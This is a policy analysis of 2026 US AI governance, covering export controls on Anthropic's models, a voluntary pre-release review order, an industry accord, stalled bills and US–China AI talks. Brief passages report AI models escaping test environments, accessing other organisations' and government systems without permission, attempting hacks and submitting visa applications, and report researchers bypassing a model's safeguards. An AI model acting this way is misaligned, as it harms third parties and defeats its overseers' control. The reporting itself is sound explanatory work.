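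The order took the third and broadest approach. Biden's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule had covered only the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that its members doubted BIS had power over remote use.

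Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might defend its position. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as one. Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a Chinese developer can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation.

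The essay replies that it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The distillation argument would also apply to every powerful American model, including those that Commerce did not restrict.

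Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the court less reason to rule on that claim.

### Anthropic's objections and the terms of the lifting

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said that the company would comply but disagreed with the order. It said that officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It also said that the software flaws involved were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

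After two weeks of tests, Anthropic added that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

Anthropic said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic was therefore asking for stronger permanent limits on American developers than the administration wanted, while opposing the order, which was the only binding limit the government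 had placed on it.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

His letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for both models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

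- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones
- tell the government about any malicious activity.

Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

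Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Although the order concerned foreigners, it led to commitments about how an American company releases its products both at home and abroad.

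### Allies and foreign customers

Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), another Reuters report. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026), which also lists NATO among those cut off.

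A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more "technological sovereignty" (Foo and Bayer (2026), in *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded more gently, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" afterwards (Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

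The G7 leaders met in France that week. President Macron led talks on letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The leaders promised closer coordination on AI in a joint statement, but were still discussing trusted-partner access when the summit ended.

The order worked against the administration's plan to have other countries build on American AI. A government that can lose access overnight has good reason to pay for an alternative, even an inferior one. French politicians called for faster support for the French developer Mistral. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models could already do most of what Fable 5 does, and American export controls cannot cut off access to them.

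### Safety, rivalry or a grudge

The government said it acted for safety, and the sequence of events supports this. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had little reason to invent a problem, since it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic did not mention such a request in either of its statements.

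Commerce also had few other ways to act. An executive order signed ten days earlier had created only a voluntary model review scheme, and no statute let the government stop a release on safety grounds. Just Security suggests that private letters may be all Commerce has unless the administration accepts broader safety rules. Loveless defends the order's speed in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and settle the technical questions later.

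But export law is a poor safety tool. On paper, the order let an American criminal use Fable 5 but barred a British hospital from using Mythos 5 to protect itself. It also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model they might have helped to fix. The technical case is also uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and said such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (S&P Global (2026)). Yet Anthropic says the centre tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Neither side has published enough to show what the centre thought on 12 June.

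If the order was meant to restrain rivals, it was badly aimed. The evidence for that aim is the letter's reference to military intelligence, along with anonymous reports that officials feared a China-linked group might reach Mythos through Fable 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats those reports as unconfirmed. A control on China could have named China, as the chip rules do, and Commerce would have had little reason to refuse Britain. Dean Ball, who worked briefly in the Trump administration, found it absurd that officials who favoured selling advanced chips to China wanted to keep the British from using American models.

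The risk that a Chinese agent could log in from London, which officials might have cited, would justify a broad order but not an exemption for Americans' accounts, since an agent can use one of those too. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, a Chinese developer also already had a model that could find the same flaws.

A good deal of circumstantial evidence also suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June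 order, and officials reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. Lutnick addressed his final letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, not to Amodei.

Some evidence suggests that the administration's main aim wasn't to hurt Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. The published terms of the settlement deal with security and include nothing about the Pentagon's demands. The administration could also have kept Anthropic's best models offline for longer than 18 days.

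A safety concern therefore seems the most likely trigger, and the order's foreign focus seems to come from the only binding law that officials had ready. The quarrel may explain why Anthropic received an order when OpenAI received a request, though OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused. If safety was the trigger, the order supports the prediction that a leading state returns to self-restraint after an incident at home. It is also a rare case of a Republican administration imposing a binding limit on an American developer against the developer's wishes, which neither partisanship nor industry lobbying explains well. But a personal grudge would explain the order without any change in how Washington weighs safety against its lead, so the support is modest.

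### Use of the tool since June

When Kessler testified in mid-July, the Anthropic order was still the only known export control on a named AI model. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and this one became public because Anthropic announced it. If another company received a narrower order and complied quietly, the public might not find out. The November 2026 rule on remote access is not a second example, since it controls chips, not models.

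The threat of a second letter may matter more than the letter itself would. At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." He expected more rules on releases of frontier models, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

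## Voluntary federal oversight of US developers in 2026

The voluntary review that Bera asked about comes from an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The order invites American developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. About sixteen months earlier, Trump had revoked the duty to report large training runs. In September, six companies signed an accord with him on internal controls and audits. Neither the order nor the accord includes a penalty for ignoring it. Two bills that would have created binding duties stalled in the Senate on the day the accord was signed.

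### Classified tests and 30 days of access

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about computer security. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies deadlines for protecting their own systems and sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws. It also tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 deals with the release of new models. It sets out a process with five steps:

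1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that standard.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
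5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The partners matter because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If a bank or water company gets the model first, it can repair its systems before criminals can use the model to attack them.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected utilities on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum and has no minimum, so a developer that gave the government its model one day before the partners would still be following the order.

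The order states that section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This statement covers only section 3, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence for Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order.

A test of what a model can do shouldn't go out of date as training becomes more efficient, unlike the computing threshold in Biden's order. But the NSA's tests are classified, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models should go through the review. The tests also cover only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

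### The draft that Trump rejected in May

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The signed version also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult when designing the process, but the secretary is not among those the NSA director consults about which models to cover.

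Before the May draft, some officials had publicly talked about an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the May and June texts both ruled this out. Trump was therefore not rejecting a licensing scheme in May.

A review's length matters more if it delays each release. American models were seven or eight months ahead of Chinese ones in early 2026, so a 90-day delay would have used up about 40% of that lead, 30 days about 13%, and 14 days about 6%. These are upper limits, since a developer could run its own final tests during the review and keep working on its next model. A government worried about losing its lead would want a short review, but so would companies eager to start selling, and the final figure was much closer to the industry's request.

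Trump signed the new version without a public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), praised him for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The administration evidently didn't want the review seen as a return to those policies. But the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models' capabilities before release.

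### The framework that nobody published

Officials had 60 days to work out the details with developers, which gave them until 1 August. They finished by early August, with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part, according to Alex Goryachev, who writes on a personal website. The White House had still not published the result on 9 September, when a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it. The letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), complained about a "confidential process" that gives the government priority access to frontier models. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington.)

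Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because if the NSA published them, developers could train their models to get the desired result and hackers might pick up ideas. It is harder to see why the rest has to be secret, such as what the government may do with a model while it has access. While the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept to them.

### The September accord

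On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk for xAI. No executive from Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop models, signed it. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, gives most of the accord's wording.

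The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits":

1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking into other systems on their own.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
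3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The last three layers are checks on the controls in the first, but the Accord sets no standard for those controls. It also doesn't specify a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold back a release. The auditors report to the company's board, and the government has no role in any of the four layers.

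Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. The text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

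The government's role grew in October. On 4 October Trump named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It formally adopted its charter later, in the middle of the month (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

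On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on the following deadlines, according to Stan. By 31 December each company is to have a team that monitors model safety, an outside auditor and a published timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and they have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes its own standards, so it can make them easy to meet.

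### The bills that stalled the same day

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed a bill to require developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. Two weeks earlier, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had announced a "kill switch" bill, named after a means of shutting down a dangerous system. Both bills stalled on 29 September.

A Republican senator's objection stopped Warner's bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate often passes bills without a recorded vote if nobody objects, and it passed two of Warner's other bills this way, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. Because one senator can block a bill under this procedure, the failure is weak evidence of what most senators thought. A senator might also object to passing such a major bill without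 a proper debate. But the objection was consistent with the White House's position that day, which was that companies should police themselves and the government should work with them instead of regulating them.

Other senators also wanted binding rules. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Other senators were negotiating a bill that would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another measure would have had the FTC enforce disclosure rules (Gold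 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

None of these had much chance before the November elections. By 16 September, the window for Congress to act was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Warner has promised to keep trying, but unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so he will have to reintroduce his.

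### The duties of 2023 and 2026

| Measure | What it asks | Of whom | With what force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Report plans for large training runs, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models; owners of very large clusters report their size and location | Legal duty |
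| Trump's order, June 2026 | Give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Voluntary |
| Accord, September 2026 | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Six signatories | Voluntary, with no penalty |
| Task force's demand, October 2026 | Report incidents | AI developers | Public warning |
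| Deadlines, December 2026 | Hire auditors and form teams by 31 December; adopt minimum standards by 31 January | The same six | Voluntary |
| Warner's bill, September 2026 | Give the government access 45 days before release | AI developers | Legal duty, had it passed |

In some ways the government asked for more in 2026 than in 2023. Biden's officials could demand paperwork about a model but had no right to use the model itself, whereas the NSA can now test a model if the developer agrees. Biden's order also did not require outside auditors or a board committee.

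However, the government gets less warning under the 2026 order than it would have under the quarterly reports that Biden's Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Officials may hear about a large model only when it is nearly ready for release, whereas the reports could have alerted them months before its training began.

The difference in legal force between Biden's "mandatory" order and the "voluntary" June order is smaller than those terms suggest. A frontier developer could easily have paid the $10,000 fine for refusing to report under Biden's order, although its executives would have taken the threat of prison seriously. A developer that refuses to cooperate under the June order risks no penalty, but it knows that Commerce shut down Anthropic's best models for 18 days.

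### Why oversight returned

The June order was a response to what AI models could do. It says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", and almost every section concerns hacking or defence against it. The administration had drafted the order before Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, so that episode can't have prompted it.

Incidents did more to bring about the Accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the securities regulator, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The June order had treated hacking as something that people do with AI, but in the September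 Accord the companies promised to stop their models from hacking unprompted.

The evidence that public opinion mattered is more circumstantial. Alarm about AI had brought senators from both parties together by mid-September, and Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterm elections. A ceremony with six famous executives was a quick way to show voters that he was acting. The election can't explain the deadlines that followed in December. But Democrats take control of Congress in January, and companies that already have auditors will be better able to argue that they don't need a new law.

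The administration therefore returned to oversight after incidents at home, as the leading-state explanation predicts. Nothing suggests that a shrinking lead was the reason, and the June order begins by declaring that the United States is still ahead. A simple party explanation does not predict the return, although a Republican preference for self-regulation could explain why it was voluntary. So could lobbying, since the industry campaigned for a shorter review. But companies wanted different things. Webindia123 reports that the White House meeting followed suggestions from technology executives that developers should slow down or risk losing control.

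### Whether voluntary commitments work

The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. Congress had several bills but no timetable, while the White House got six of the most important companies to sign in one afternoon. The companies also agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is much easier than amending a statute. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open (Londono 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

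A voluntary scheme can also become harder to refuse over time. In *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the law firm Taft expects that taking part in the June review may become normal in the industry. Another firm, Skadden, thinks the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, according to its *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Promises can also have legal consequences. A company that advertised audits but didn't carry them out would risk action by the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a board committee ignored a warning in an auditor's report, shareholders could use the report against the directors in court.

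Critics can point out that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all promised in 2023 to test their models before release, and that some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a serious problem for a scheme whose second layer is an internal team, because executives can ignore the team even when it is right.

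Outside auditors should help, but the companies choose and pay them. This is also normal for financial auditors in the US, but federal rules set out how those auditors must do their job, and regulators can inspect their work and punish them. An AI auditor under the Accord has no common standard to apply, answers to no regulator, and need not publish anything. The companies' openness about their own failures is a reason to trust them, though California law also requires them to report some serious incidents.

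Competition also makes any voluntary promise harder to keep. If an auditor finds a problem that would take six weeks to fix, the company must either wait while its competitors release their models or decide that the problem isn't so serious. A binding rule like Warner's would reduce that pressure by requiring every American developer to allow the same 45 days. It would not restrain Chinese developers, so its supporters also need to answer the argument about the American lead.

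## China's response and the US–China talks of 2026

China responded to the American chip controls by building its own chips, refusing many of the Nvidia chips it could have bought, and restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American industry needs. Washington suspended an export rule partly because of the rare-earth restrictions. In 2026 Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has agreed to limit its own AI development, and both have kept restricting what the other can buy.

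### Replacing American chips

The Chinese government has subsidised chipmaking for more than a decade. In May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In the summer of 2025, just as Washington began to allow sales of the H20, Beijing started to discourage purchases of American chips. Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had offended senior officials, according to the Financial Times. At the end of July the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20. Reuters reported in November that Beijing had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

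Beijing had further objections to the H200. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that sending the chips through an American laboratory made Beijing worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. Paying a share of the price to the US government would also have meant accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. Chinese officials don't all agree, however. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's top AI companies want the computing power, while security officials will accept American chips only as a stopgap.

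Discouraging these purchases slows Chinese AI companies for now, but it isn't self-restraint, because Beijing wants to stop depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

According to the Fudan researchers, Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025. This share is based on the number of chips rather than their computing power. American controls helped raise it by keeping Nvidia's best products out of the market. McGuire estimates in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies in 2026. The two figures can both be right because China is replacing American chips at home but has far less computing power than American developers.

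### Rare earths and the Busan truce

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. On 29 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls.

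The new Chinese rules resembled the American ones. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship a product from one foreign country to another if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The usual American threshold for goods going to China is 25%. A Dutch company selling a $200,000 machine to Taiwan could have needed Beijing's permission because the machine contained $200 worth of Chinese rare earths. China also planned to review applications case by case when the buyer made advanced chips or did AI research with possible military uses.

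Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. China announced only a one-year suspension of the October rules and left the April licences in place. Later American documents fit China's version better. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published after the May summit, shows that China was still promising to address shortages of yttrium, scandium and other metals. The two sides were still working on the problem in September, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

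Fox Business's *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that, in return, Washington delayed its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies until 10 November 2026. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the presidents endorsed an extension of the trade arrangements in September. The truce now expires in January 2027, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

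China's restrictions on rare earths fit the prediction that a follower will retaliate, but they complicate the idea that leading in AI makes a state prefer to restrain others. China is behind in AI but far ahead in rare earths, and it used that lead much as Washington had used its lead in chips. Perhaps any state that controls something its rivals need will be tempted to restrict access to it.

### The draft controls on AI exports

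On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said the controls were meant partly to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

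Under the draft, a Chinese developer could let a Brazilian bank use a restricted model online but would need a licence to install it on the bank's own servers. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule made the same distinction for American models and also exempted published models. Like that rule, the Chinese draft would restrain foreigners. At home, a Chinese developer could still train and sell any model that domestic law allowed.

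### Whether China's governance proposals would bind China

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a phrase that fairly describes how Beijing sees the chip controls. China wants the United Nations to play the central role and rules to rest on "broad consensus", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

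The initiative would restrain China very little. It sets no limit on training, gives nobody the right to inspect a Chinese laboratory, and includes no penalties. A consensus rule also lets China block anything it opposes. The most specific demand is that the United States give up its chip controls. The Paris declaration, which China signed, also placed no limits on anyone.

Since 2023 Chinese law has required developers to register public chatbots and pass a security assessment, which no American federal law requires. This counts as self-restraint under the definition used for the United States, because it makes developers answerable to the state. But the assessment partly tests political content, and the government is also promoting AI throughout the economy under a programme called "AI Plus". Beijing has shown that it will control its developers, but not that it would let another country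 check whether it was doing so, or that it would slow its most advanced models for the sake of safety.

Some Chinese scientists would go further. Zeng Yi, for example, signed the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments, though his signature doesn't commit the government to anything. MIRI, an American research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, includes him in its collection *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

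### Four meetings and what they put in writing

| Meeting | Written record | Reported by one side | Chip controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries, no joint statement | Former US officials: China was not serious about safety | China objected to them |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China: agreement to hold an AI dialogue. US fact sheet: nothing on AI | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | Conflicting American accounts |
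| Washington, September 2026 | Both sides: a dialogue and an incident channel | White House: both agreed to call AI "super intelligence" | Not among China's eight listed outcomes |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No written statement of the military agreement | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions | Bessent: Trump took a "very firm line" |

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department sent technical specialists to discuss risks, while diplomats from the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, says in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* that Beijing used the talks mainly "to gather information about the United States". McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, recalls Chinese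 diplomats complaining about export controls. Hart and McGuire are both describing a rival's motives, but China's own summary confirms that it objected strongly to the chip restrictions.

The two countries issued their statement on human control over nuclear weapons later that year. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already wanted to keep humans in charge and said so publicly. The dialogue had no second round under Biden, and the second Trump administration showed little interest in one until 2026.

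On 19 May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The commitment appears only in the Chinese record. The White House fact sheet on that month's summit covers aircraft, soybeans and beef but does not mention AI.

Treasury Secretary Bessent had given more detail on television, saying the two countries would agree on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Under this goal, both governments would restrain criminals and terrorists, which is much easier than restraining themselves. Trump was less committed, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while the two countries were competing.

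Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. This time the two sides published nearly the same commitment, to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November" according to the White House, and in November according to China. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but China's official English-language list still calls the technology AI.

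The channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick, credible warning could prevent retaliation. Such a case is no longer far-fetched after the incidents that American developers disclosed in 2026. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Without a duty to report, a government can stay silent about its own failures.

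The day after Xi left, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said of China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "Integrate" could mean sharing technology, which the dialogue did not require. Three days later he said more clearly that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because this would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones, according to *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

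These remarks are some of the most direct evidence that the American lead discourages restraint, since Trump gave the lead as his reason. He also mentioned wanting to help American companies, so it's unclear from the remarks how much each reason mattered. Bessent had drawn the opposite conclusion in May, when he said that the United States could discuss AI with China because it was ahead.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took a position between the two. He supported dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). That condition allows an exchange of information but probably rules out a shared limit on training.

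At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance reports that the two leaders also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

Bessent then announced what sounded like a larger agreement. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might require only that a general approve the campaign. The Voice of America reported that the agreement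 didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The broad version so far rests on one official's account of a conversation. If both governments confirmed it, it would go beyond the 2024 nuclear statement.

### Whether chip controls were on the table

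In Beijing, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Bloomberg that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day, according to the Fudan researchers, Trump said that the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Jensen Huang had joined the president's plane at the last minute. During the summit, news broke that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s.

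In September, The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) mentioned that China was still criticizing the controls. In November, Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy after Trump took a "very firm line". The remark may mean that Xi asked for a better chip, or only that Trump had not changed his policy.

The US and Chinese presidents probably discussed chip controls in 2026, but no public document shows that either side offered to trade them for a limit on AI. In the trade talks, Washington relaxed export controls in return for minerals, but there is no sign that it has sought AI safety commitments in the same way.

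### Measures against Chinese AI models

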